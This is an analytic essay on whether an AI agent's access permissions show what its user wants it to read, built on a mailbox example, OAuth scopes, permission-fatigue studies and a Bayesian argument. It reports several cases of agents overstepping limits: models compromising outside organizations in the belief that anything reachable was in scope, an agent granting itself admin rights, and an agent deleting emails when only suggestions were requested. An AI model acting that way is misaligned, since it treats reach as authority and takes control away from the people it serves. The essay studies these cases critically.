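# Access permissions as evidence of what a user wants an AI agent to look at

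## Access, authority and intent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts, so it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. An agent needs access to the mail, files or money it works with, and the principal usually grants that access once, before the first task, and grants far more than any single task needs. People who build or use agents then have to decide how much that access shows about what the principal wants the agent to look at. Lawyers and philosophers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because human agents also hold keys to rooms they have no reason to enter for their task.

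Suppose Maya connects an agent to her mailbox. The connection screen offers access to the whole mailbox or none of it, and she grants full access. She then asks the agent for the date of her next dental appointment. The date is in a message from her dental practice, but the agent can just as easily open her solicitor's letters about her divorce. Maya gave the agent access to those letters without ever mentioning them, and it isn't obvious what that shows about whether she wants it to read them.

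### How an agent comes to hold access

Maya's account with her mail provider ties her messages to her name and password. When she logs in, the provider authenticates her, or checks who she is. It then shows her a screen that names the agent's software and the kind of access it requests. Once she approves, the provider issues the software a token, a string of characters that the software sends with each later request, so she doesn't have to give the agent her password. The usual standard for this exchange is OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as the primary way to authorize agents under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which models reach outside tools and data.

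A token closely resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder called a capability in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: an unforgeable ticket that counts as "incontestable proof that the presenter is authorized" to have access. The mail server checks that the token is genuine and covers the request, but it has no information about the task the user gave the agent.

A token's scope defines what it covers. Google's documentation for Gmail developers describes a scope as a string that names the application, the kind of data and the level of access. Gmail has separate scopes for reading messages, sending them and editing labels, among others, but none for a single sender, label or topic. One scope gives access only to headers and labels, and a few apply only while the user is running an add-on. Neither kind would let Maya's agent find her appointment by itself, unless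 the practice put the date in the subject line. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can, but the narrowest one that lets the agent answer Maya's question also lets it read the solicitor's emails.

Inside companies, access more often comes through a role. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as maintainer of a software project, and every person or program in that role gets all of them. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gives the example of a service account on a platform for building and releasing software. The account can cancel any job in the project, although the current ticket concerns only one pipeline.

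Providers change these limits. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reports that from 1 February 2027 Google's terms will require agents to reach Gmail through Google's own MCP server. The server's generally available tools can search mail, read threads, create drafts and apply labels, but they cannot send mail. Judging by those tools, the rule will considerably reduce what an agent can do with Maya's mail but only slightly reduce what it can read.

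NIST's glossary defines the security principle of *least privilege* as restricting users, or "processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum they need for their assigned tasks. An AI agent is such a process. Under perfect least privilege, Maya's agent could have opened only the dental practice's message. Access would then be excellent evidence of authority, because the agent could reach only what its task required. But Booth and colleagues list it as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need to take. Maya has the same difficulty on a small scale, since next week she may ask the same agent what the solicitor wants her to sign.

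Much of the field's vocabulary nevertheless equates access with authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "authorize" as granting a principal access to certain information. (Their principal is the party that receives access. In the law of agency, whose usage suits AI agents better, the principal is the party that hands over the task, in this case Maya.) A note under NIST's *privilege* entry describes privileges as "the authorized behavior of a subject". More recent work separates access from authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

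### Four questions about the solicitor's letters

The agent has technical permission to open the letters if no system will stop it, and authority to open them if Maya has entitled it to. Her intent is whether she wants the agent to look at them for this task, and her hypothetical consent is whether she would agree if it asked her.

Each of these requires different evidence. Anyone can check technical permission by reading the token's scope or attempting access. Authority depends on what Maya has conveyed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the American Law Institute's definition of agency, which requires a principal who "manifests assent" to the agent's acting for her and under her control. Under that definition, a wish Maya kept to herself gives the agent no authority, and an unexpressed reservation may not reduce the authority she has given.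 Intent is a fact about her mind. Hypothetical consent is the hardest to establish because it concerns a conversation that never took place, and the answer may depend on how the agent would have phrased the question.

When Maya asks about the dentist, the agent can open the solicitor's letters, but the natural answer to the other three questions is no. People will mostly dispute the "no" on authority, because Maya did approve access to everything. Small changes to the story, though, can make the answers to any two of the questions differ.

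| What separates | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Technical permission without authority | Maya asks for her dental appointment. The agent can open the solicitor's letters, but she has given it no work that involves them. |
| Intent without technical permission | Maya asks what the solicitor wrote about the house. Her connection shows only headers, so the agent cannot open the letter she wants it to read. |
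| Hypothetical consent without technical permission | The solicitor's latest letter went to Maya's work address, which she never connected. If the agent asked to look there, she would let it. |
| Authority without intent | Maya tells the agent to read every message in her inbox and list the ones she has not answered. Her words cover the solicitor's letters. She had forgotten they were there and does not want them opened. |
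| Hypothetical consent without authority | The dental practice offers a new date that may clash with a court hearing. The hearing date is in a letter. Maya would say "go ahead and check", but the agent opens the letter without asking. |
| Intent without hypothetical consent | Maya wants to know what the solicitor's bill comes to. A prompt asking to "read your legal correspondence" would alarm her, and she would refuse. |

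People are most likely to disagree about the court hearing case, since the agent did something useful that Maya would have approved. Zhang, Li and colleagues open their paper with a similar case. Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent produces the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily finds that the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted emails were promotions, and she might well have approved every one of those actions. However, she had asked for suggestions, and Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent exceeded its authority whether or not any harm followed, because the action weakens her control over what the agent does. A user could object that this matters little if nothing was lost. That objection has some force for deleted promotions but less for divorce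 letters, because Maya may care who reads them even if nothing further happens, and the agent has to guess whether she would mind before it knows what a letter contains.

Hypothetical consent is also easy to confuse with implied consent, which is actual consent that a person expresses through conduct and circumstances instead of explicit words. Maya never told the agent that it may search her mail for the name of the dental practice, but she implied it by asking for the date, so nobody needs to imagine what she would say if asked. Theories of consent differ on how far the consent implied by a person's actions extends.

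An agent's capability doesn't determine its authority. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a weak model can hold broad credentials, and a model that reasons well may have no authority to act. A more capable agent may be better at working out what Maya wants, but that doesn't give it a right to her letters.

### Permitted actions and delegated actions

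In the notation of Kanchi, who ran an experiment on agents that share infrastructure, P is the set of actions that the system permits, and D is the subset that the agent's instructions assign to it. P \ D ("P without D") is the set of actions that the agent can take but that nobody assigned to it. For Maya's request, P includes opening every message she has, and D includes searching for the dental practice and opening the messages it sent. Opening the solicitor's letters is in P \ D.

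Human workplaces also have a gap between access and authorization, and they mostly manage it without software. Kanchi's example is an engineer with access to a company's live systems who restarts another team's service without being asked. Nothing blocked the engineer, but the company will still treat the restart as an incident. Engineers call this an unauthorized change, a term that would make no sense if access already amounted to authorization.

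Placing D inside P is a simplification, because an agent can have authority to do something it cannot do. For example, Maya could tell her agent to write back to the dental practice and confirm, when its Gmail tools cannot send email. This is a nuisance, but Maya will usually notice at once because the agent fails, whereas an agent that acts in P \ D can succeed without anyone noticing.

P also has a clearer boundary than D. A server can always use the settings to determine whether an action is in P, but D depends on the meaning of a sentence that Maya typed. Zhang and colleagues make this contrast between role-based systems, which draw binary lines, and instructions in ordinary language, which are ambiguous and depend on context. D surely includes opening last year's reminder from the practice to check that it is the same dentist. But a search for "dental" might also return a letter in which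 the solicitor lists dental insurance among the things to settle. That letter almost certainly doesn't contain the appointment. Most people would say that the agent should leave it closed, though I doubt they would all give the same reason.

Kanchi defines a violation as a *state-changing* action in P \ D, and the experiment's detector counts one only if the action altered something that belonged to another agent. That suits a study of agents that cancel each other's jobs. Zhu and Cai likewise describe delegated authority in terms of the state changes a system may initiate. But reading leaves a mailbox unchanged, so on Kanchi's definition, an agent that opened every one of the solicitor's letters while looking for the dental appointment would have committed no violation.

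That is the wrong result for Maya, and other work on agents does count reading. Surapani and colleagues treat both reads and writes as actions that need authorization, while granting that their consequences differ. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents take in, as opposed to what they disclose. In its opening example, a task needs one vital sign from a patient's record, but the agent also fetches the patient's national ID and home address. The paper counts the fetching itself as the leak, partly because data in the agent's working context can influence later steps, appear in a reply or be obtained by an attacker. Maya's objection applies even if none of that happens, so the relevant region for her is all of P \ D, including the actions that change nothing.

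PrivacyPeek's boundary is narrower than D, however. It includes an item only if the agent needs it to complete the task correctly, so last year's dental reminder would probably fall outside. Maya's request allows more. An agent can look at something it turns out not to need and still be within its authority, just as a human assistant may open the wrong folder while looking for the right one.

The question about access is whether an action's being in P is evidence that it is in D, and if so, how strong that evidence is. If pressing the button had itself conferred authority over everything within reach, as some people argue, D would equal P and there would be nothing left to infer. Agents have also acted on something like that view. Kanchi quotes Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that Claude models compromised three outside organizations during security evaluations, in the false belief that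 "all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". Their instructions had placed those systems out of reach, which makes the case much worse than Maya's, but the models likewise inferred what someone meant them to touch from what they could reach.

Take any action *a* that an agent might perform somewhere in Maya's accounts. Because D lies inside P, the probability that *a* is delegated, given that it is permitted, is

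Pr(*a* ∈ D | *a* ∈ P) = Pr(*a* ∈ D) / Pr(*a* ∈ P).

The right-hand side is never smaller than Pr(*a* ∈ D), so permission is always some evidence unless P already contains every action under consideration. The increase in probability is large when P is small and shrinks as P grows. Maya connected her mailbox and not her bank account, which is a fair reason to think she is more likely to want the agent to look at her mail than at her bank balance. But it doesn't help the agent choose between the dental practice's message and the solicitor's letters, because a single press of the button put both in P.

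## Why access is granted more broadly than anyone intends

Maya's one click gave access to the solicitor's letters because her mail provider offered no narrower option. She made a coarse grant, which is one that covers much more than the task needs because narrower options are missing or tedious to set up. Missing options explain only some coarse grants. Some people skip a narrower option, some set one up and find within hours that it no longer fits, and some click "allow" so often that they stop reading the requests.

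### The choices on offer

Gmail's lack of a scope for a single sender or topic is typical of OAuth. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which proposes a replacement, says that a scope restricts the operator (the action) but not the operands (what it acts on). In Maya's case, "read" is the operator and the dental practice's message is the operand.

Users seldom pick the scope themselves. Google's catalogue of 517 of its programming interfaces lists the scopes that would authorize each method, and the developer chooses among them. Even a careful developer may find no single narrowest choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a task in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, for which either of two permissions is enough. Microsoft rates both at the same level of privilege, but each allows something the other doesn't. Since the task can be done without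 that extra access, either permission grants more than the task needs.

Access also widens when an agent works through MCP, because the user usually approves a tool rather than a particular use of it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent review one public issue (a posted bug report or request) on the code-sharing site GitHub. That approval may give the agent access to every repository the tool can reach.

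In their other example, a user wants the agent to find pricing data in a sales folder and permanently approves a file-search tool, but only for the sales project. That restriction only determines when the rule applies, so while the agent is working on the sales project, it can search the user's entire home directory without a new prompt. In a small trial with 16 people, Li and colleagues offered standing permissions limited to particular places and recipients, and participants chose these 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones under ordinary prompts. This suggests that permissions are usually broad in good part because of the options users are offered.

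### Tasks change faster than permissions

Better menus would help only until the task changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) discusses an attack that a read-only token for a single repository would have prevented. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A user who started with the ideal token would have to replace it twice.

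Kanchi describes the same mismatch inside companies. Administrators rarely change a role's permissions, while managers reassign work by the hour, and no organization issues a new access policy for every ticket. Whoever sets the permissions therefore has to cover every task that might come up. If three tasks need different permissions, a standing grant has to include all of them, so it will be too broad for each task even if every permission is needed for at least one.

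*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examines a task-management application with five functions that share one database table. Each function needs only one permission, but the developer wrote a single policy for all five, with six permissions. Every function therefore has five permissions it never uses, so the function that lists tasks can also delete them.

### Narrowing takes work and over-granting raises no error

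That application comes from one of the largest recent measurements of excess access. Yeboah-Duako and Datta analyzed 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. Their software reads an application's source code, finds the calls to other Amazon services, works out which permissions those calls require, and compares them with the permissions the developer granted. In total, the developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the code needed only 1,896.

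Wildcards inflate the total because a developer can type an asterisk instead of a list of actions, which may grant hundreds of permissions at once. The 184 applications with wildcards held 2,878 permissions on average, and the other 605 held about 15. The medians, nine permissions granted and one needed, are more informative. By this analysis, 376 applications, or 47.7%, held more permissions than they needed.

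These figures come from code, not usage logs, so a permission counts as "needed" if the software found a call that requires it. The software can miss calls that pass through other companies' libraries, which would make some grants look more excessive than they are. To check for this, Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried to run five of the applications with the reduced permissions, and they traced one failure to a permission that the analysis had wrongly removed. Lambda functions are conventional programs whose needs are settled in advance, so the study can't show how large the gap between granted and needed permissions is for AI agents.

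The developers probably granted extra permissions because it was easier. Amazon's documentation of which call needs which permission is scattered and incomplete, and a developer would have to work through it for every function. A missing permission stops the program with an error, whereas an unnecessary one produces no message. Only 52 of the 789 applications had a separate policy for each function and no shared one. According to Surapani and colleagues, developers are similarly tempted to give AI agents many tools and broad credentials at the start, because people value agents for their flexibility.

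Agents take the same shortcut when they set up access for others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

Once a grant exists, nothing prompts anyone to withdraw it. One application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied held 126 permissions for Amazon's image-recognition service, which its code never called. They attribute such unused permissions to features that developers planned but never built, or built and later removed. In another application, 517 of 570 permissions belonged to a deployment tool that the running program did not need. Deleting a permission can break something, so a developer who isn't sure what it was for has a reason to keep it.

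A person who connects an agent through MCP faces a further obstacle, because the protocol itself has no way to revoke a permission. Li and colleagues note that it leaves all such decisions to the program that hosts the agent.

Access can also widen without any action by the person who granted it. In December 2021, Amazon mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service, when it had meant to allow access only to information about the files. The change affected customers who already relied on that policy.

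### What phone users would have blocked

Asking the user at each use would seem to solve most of this. Researchers first studied the idea closely on phones. In the early 2010s, Android users installing an app saw a list of everything it might do, and had to accept the whole list or go without the app. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people read these screens and even fewer understood them, according to *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015).

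Wijesekera and colleagues then looked at what apps did with the access. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. Three quarters of these came when the user had no sign that the app was running. The phones occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants the screenshots, told them what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have prevented it.

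Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, although Android had allowed every one. They thought 79 of the 149 had nothing to do with what the app was for. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Participants might have blocked fewer requests outside the laboratory, where blocking can stop an app from working. An earlier system that let users withhold data broke a third of the apps its makers tested. But even if participants would have blocked only half as many requests, accepting the installation screen was poor evidence of what they wanted.

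Asking users every time was impractical because apps requested the sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds. iPhones asked once, when an app first tried to use a resource, and Android later adopted the same approach. Wijesekera and colleagues had already objected that a user may say yes in one situation and be surprised when the app uses that permission in another. A follow-up, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposed software that would learn a user's preferences and treat a request differently when circumstances changed.

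AI agents have brought the problem back. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Anthropic's Ashley Zlatinov on agents that ask for approval "every 15 or 20 seconds", almost the same interval as on the phones. Their requests are also harder to judge. A phone user had to decide whether an app should have her location, and the developer had already fixed what the app would do. A coding agent makes up its commands as it works. Salerno, Gao and colleagues point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that the user has to judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task.

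A permission prompt often gives the user little information about what she is approving. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of agents damaging files that the paper analyzes, failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

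### Approval by habit

The most detailed figures on how people answer agents' prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its original default mode, Claude Code asks before running most commands or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and that many set up blanket rules "for convenience". The company's August 2026 article puts acceptance at 97% and reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

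Most commands are harmless, so a user who studied every prompt might also approve 97% of them, and a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

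The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and people may well take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing prompts with an automatic check. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the setting, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. In ordinary use, too, users reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They evidently read some of what they approve, and they reject much more when they see the whole course of action.

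In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest, at 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

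Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

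When asked about access in general, two thirds of the same respondents (67.3%) said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Maya, like plenty of other people, has granted access that most of these practitioners say they would refuse. These answers are self-reported, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more cautious than average. Still, many users evidently care what access is for, and their permission settings don't record this.

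### How much of this is misconfiguration?

For the Lambda applications, overly broad permissions are largely bad settings that someone ought to fix. The code is complete when the developer deploys it, so software can work out which permissions it needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's analysis took a little over three minutes per application on average.

The access an agent needs depends on what its user asks next. *SkillScope* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One of its examples is a skill that analyzes a code repository, gathers information about the user's computer and sends a report to a preset address. Sending the report is appropriate if the user asked for one that includes this information and wanted it sent there, but excessive if she asked only for an analysis of the code. Even a competent person can't choose a fixed setting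 for that skill that is right for both requests.

Kanchi concludes that least privilege for each task "is not achievable at scale", but gives no measurements and assumes that people would have to rewrite access policies by hand. Software can do some of that work. The system in *Beyond OAuth* takes a request in ordinary language, works out which server calls it implies, and permits only those. It allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call, both in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, and in a separate deployment.

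Surapani and colleagues are more cautious about this approach. They note that dividing a task into permitted calls can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests for more than the user intended. They also want evaluations to count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. Maya's request would be hard for any such system to handle, because nobody knows which message contains her appointment before searching for it.

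Sandboxes offer stronger evidence against Kanchi's claim, at least for programming. A sandbox is an enclosed environment whose limits the operating system enforces. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version in which the user lists the folders and network addresses the agent may use. The agent works freely within those limits, and the user gets a notification only when it tries to go beyond them. The cloud version creates a new sandbox for each session and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside it. A separate program checks each change the agent submits, for example to make sure it goes only to the branch (working copy of the code) chosen for that session. This comes close to granting access separately for each task, without anyone having to write a new policy every time.

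Sandboxing also spares users many prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code and reports that the coding agents Codex and GitHub Copilot follow the same pattern. Kanchi accepts the exception and excludes agents that run in a tight sandbox for each task.

However, Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox for Claude Code's command tool doesn't enclose MCP servers, which run directly on the user's machine. An agent that read Maya's mail through such a server would be outside that sandbox. Other arrangements enclose the whole agent, but its token would still give it access to the whole mailbox.

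Programming suits sandboxes because a project already has its own folder and a task can have its own branch. Maya could give the dental practice its own label in Gmail, but Gmail has no scope that limits access to a single label. Kanchi's claim is too strong for agents that write code, but it is still close to the truth for agents that read mail.

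## How much a grant reveals about intent

Maya's mail provider gave her no way to connect the dental practice's messages without also connecting her solicitor's letters. Her click is still some evidence that she wanted the agent to read the letters, because anyone who wants an agent to read something has to give it access first. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a way to calculate how strong that evidence is.

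### Three connection screens

Let H be the hypothesis that Maya wants the agent to open the solicitor's letters for the present task, and let G be the grant she made. In odds form, the rule is

Pr(H | G) / Pr(not H | G) = [Pr(H) / Pr(not H)] × [Pr(G | H) / Pr(G | not H)].

The first bracket is the prior odds on H, after the agent has heard the request but before it considers the grant. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely Maya was to make this grant if she wants the letters opened than if she doesn't. If the ratio is 1, the grant leaves the odds unchanged, however broad it is.

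All the probabilities below are invented. Maya has asked for the date of her dental appointment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she wants the letters opened for this, which allows for unlikely cases such as her remembering that she once gave the solicitor the date. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Now suppose she had seen one of three connection screens.

| Connection screen | Chance of this grant if she wants the letters opened | Chance if she does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the grant |
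|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mailbox or nothing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 2.1% |
| List of folders, all ticked in advance | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.8% |
| List of folders, none ticked, and she ticks "Solicitor" | 0.90 | 0.03 | 30 | 38% |

The agent has the same technical permission to open the letters in all three cases. Whether the right figure is 2% or 38% depends on which screen Maya saw, and her token doesn't record that. The third row also assumes that she ticked the folder with this task in mind. Even so, she more likely ticked it by mistake or for some other reason, because the letters had so little to do with her question.

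A common grant can be only weak evidence of intent. Since Pr(G | H) can't exceed 1, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / Pr(G | not H). If 90% of people who don't want their letters read would press the button anyway, the ratio is at most 1.11, and the 2% can rise only to 2.2%. Permission prompts may have a similar limit. If people generally approved unwanted actions as often as Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse the dangerous command (86.4% of the time), an approval could multiply the odds by at most 1.16. The limit is probably higher for people with their own files at stake.

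### The request does most of the work

Next week Maya asks what the solicitor wants her to sign. Before considering the grant, the agent might estimate a 95% chance that she wants the letters opened. The all-or-nothing grant raises that to 95.3%. The grant multiplies the odds by only 1.06, whereas the change in her request multiplied them by 931.

The agent can likewise be confident that Maya wants it to open the dental practice's messages, because she asked a question that they answer. Her grant lets the agent open them but adds almost nothing to that confidence.

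Someone might object that a prior of 2% is too low, because users often welcome an agent that looks around for context. If the prior is 30% instead, the all-or-nothing grant raises it to 31%. The breadth of users' permissions therefore won't help settle the disagreement over the prior, which requires finding out what users want when they ask such questions.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes software in which the grant sets the agent's standing authority, and the current request can narrow that authority but never widen it. The paper defines intent by the content of the request rather than the user's unobservable mental state, so the software doesn't have to estimate probabilities about that state. But when the request is vague, the software has little information about intent.

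### What makes a grant informative

A grant is informative when people who don't want the item used would seldom make it. That depends first on what else they could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model the things people do around robots, from giving instructions to pressing the off switch, as choices from a set of options C. With some simplification, the chance that a person picks option c is

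Pr(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, r(c) is how good the result of c is by her own standards, and β is how reliably she picks better options over worse ones. If C has only one member, the fraction equals 1 whatever she wants, so an observer learns nothing from her choice. Maya had two options, full access and no access. Her click shows that she prefers an agent with full access to no agent, and neither option lets her compare an agent that reads the letters with one that leaves them closed.

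An option also has to be one that Maya noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never saw the cheaper, fuller one beside it. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, a person demonstrating a route considers only routes that end at the goal, so she gives a long one that crosses lava. The robot assumes that she also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava, so it badly misjudges what she values. In their randomized trials, the typical wrong assumption about a person's options did no harm because it didn't change the robot's behavior. But an agent that wrongly assumes Maya considered and rejected a narrower option is making the same kind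 of mistake as the robot in the lava simulation.

Maya's effort is evidence that she wants the agent to look at an item only if she spends it on that item. Taking an hour to install the agent shows only that she wants an agent. Ticking "Solicitor" by hand takes a second, but few people would do it without some interest in that folder. This is why the chance that she would grant access to the folder without wanting the agent to look at it falls from 0.70 on the second screen to 0.03 on the third.

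A specific grant reveals more about intent than a bundled one, because a user might grant a bundle for the sake of any item in it. Suppose one box covers 40 folders, including the letters, and Maya ticks it if she wants the agent to use any of them. If each of the other 39 folders has an independent 10% chance of being useful to her, she will tick the box 98% of the time even if she has no interest in the letters. The tick therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.02 as evidence that she wants the agent to use the letters.

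Recency and closeness to the present task come out of one calculation. Let N mean that Maya needed a folder when she ticked it, and suppose she ticks needed folders with probability 0.90 and others with probability 0.03. Let *a* be the probability of N if she wants the folder opened today, and *b* the probability of N if she doesn't. If today's wish has no link to the tick except through that earlier need, the likelihood ratio is

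(0.03 + 0.87*a*) / (0.03 + 0.87*b*).

When she ticks the folder for the present task, *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, so the ratio is close to 30. Months later, after many tasks, *a* might be 0.5 and *b* 0.4, which lowers the ratio to 1.23.

Suppose Maya ticked a folder called "Tax" last year so that the agent could collect her receipts. The agent knows why she ticked it, so N is certain whether or not she wants the folder opened today, and *a*, *b* and their ratio all equal 1. The permission is still in force, but her tick, which was excellent evidence last year, is no evidence about whether she wants the folder opened for today's dental question. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that there is usually no mechanism for noticing. Zhu and Cai want lasting permissions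 to have explicit renewal conditions, which would at least give Maya an occasion to untick the folder.

### Why an exclusion usually counts for more

On the second screen, where every folder starts out ticked, suppose Maya unticks "Solicitor". According to the table, she would do that with probability 0.02 if she wanted the letters opened and 0.30 if she didn't, so the odds that she wants them opened fall by a factor of 15. Leaving the folder ticked raised those odds by a factor of only 1.4. Once she unticks it, the probability that she wants the letters opened falls from 2% to 0.14% for the dental question, and from 95% to 56% for the question about signing. Even 56% is low enough that an agent should ask before opening a copy of the letter it finds in her downloads folder.

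A tick that was already there has many possible explanations, including that Maya never looked at the list, but if she removed one particular tick, her reason very likely had to do with that folder. An off switch provides similar evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat a person who turns a robot off as having chosen that over doing nothing, so the robot can infer that she preferred stopping it to letting it do whatever it was about to do. The robot can infer less from an untouched switch, because it may be that nobody was watching.

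Not every refusal is this informative. If Maya turns down the all-or-nothing screen, the odds that she wants the letters opened only halve, since she could have been worried about anything in the mailbox. On the third screen, where she has to tick folders herself, leaving "Solicitor" blank takes no effort, so it cuts the odds by a factor of about 10, while ticking it multiplies them by 30. In general, an act that departs from the default is stronger evidence than one that keeps it. Most agents have broad access by default, so exclusions usually count for more than grants.

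### "She could have narrowed it"

A developer whose agent had read the letters might defend it by saying that Maya could have limited its access and chose not to. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Maya could have set up access that left out the letters and still let the agent do its work.
2. She knew that she could.
3. If she had minded the agent reading the letters, she would have done it.
4. She did not do it.
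5. Therefore she accepts the agent reading them.

The fourth premise is true, but the first is false for Gmail, whose permissions don't distinguish between senders. Elsewhere, a determined user may be able to limit access, for example by forwarding selected mail to a second account and connecting only that one.

The second premise fails for a user who never thought of the letters. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a guide to probabilistic models of how people choose their words, distinguishes the cost of an expression from its salience, or how easily it comes to mind. Being more rational would help a speaker economize on cost, but it wouldn't make her think of an expression that never occurred to her. Similarly, being rational doesn't make a user think of every exception to a grant. Maya can be perfectly sensible and still not have her divorce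 in mind when she connects an agent to find a dental appointment.

The third premise fails when narrowing access is costly. Say Maya would pay £200 to keep the agent out of her letters, and setting up a second account would take half an hour, which she values at £15. She expects the agent to stick to what she asks, so she puts the chance that it will ever open the letters at 1 in 100. Narrowing would then cost her £15 to avoid an expected loss of £2. She leaves the access broad, even though she would mind a great deal if the agent read the letters. An observer can infer from her choice only that the chance of a reading, multiplied by how much she would mind it, was less than £15.

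Acting on the inference also undermines it. Maya's estimate of 1 in 100 assumed that the agent wouldn't treat broad access as an invitation. If agents followed the argument from premise 4 and opened whatever they could reach, the chance would be close to 1, the expected loss would be close to £200, and she would have set up the second account. Users who leave access broad do accept this behaviour if they know about it and have an easy way to narrow the grant, but a user who connected her mailbox before learning about it chose under a different assumption.

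The third premise holds when users can easily narrow the access they grant. If Maya reads a short list of folders and leaves "Solicitor" ticked, that is decent evidence that she doesn't mind much. The small trial by Li and colleagues suggests that many people who grant unlimited access would narrow it if the prompt made that easy.

Even if we accept every premise, it strictly follows only that Maya doesn't mind the letters being opened. Wanting them opened for this task is a stronger attitude. Whether not minding amounts to consent is a question for theories of consent.

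### What people convey by not saying more

People routinely draw conclusions from what others leave out of a conversation, and they are often right to. In the classic account, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice held that speakers normally cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the exchange requires. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

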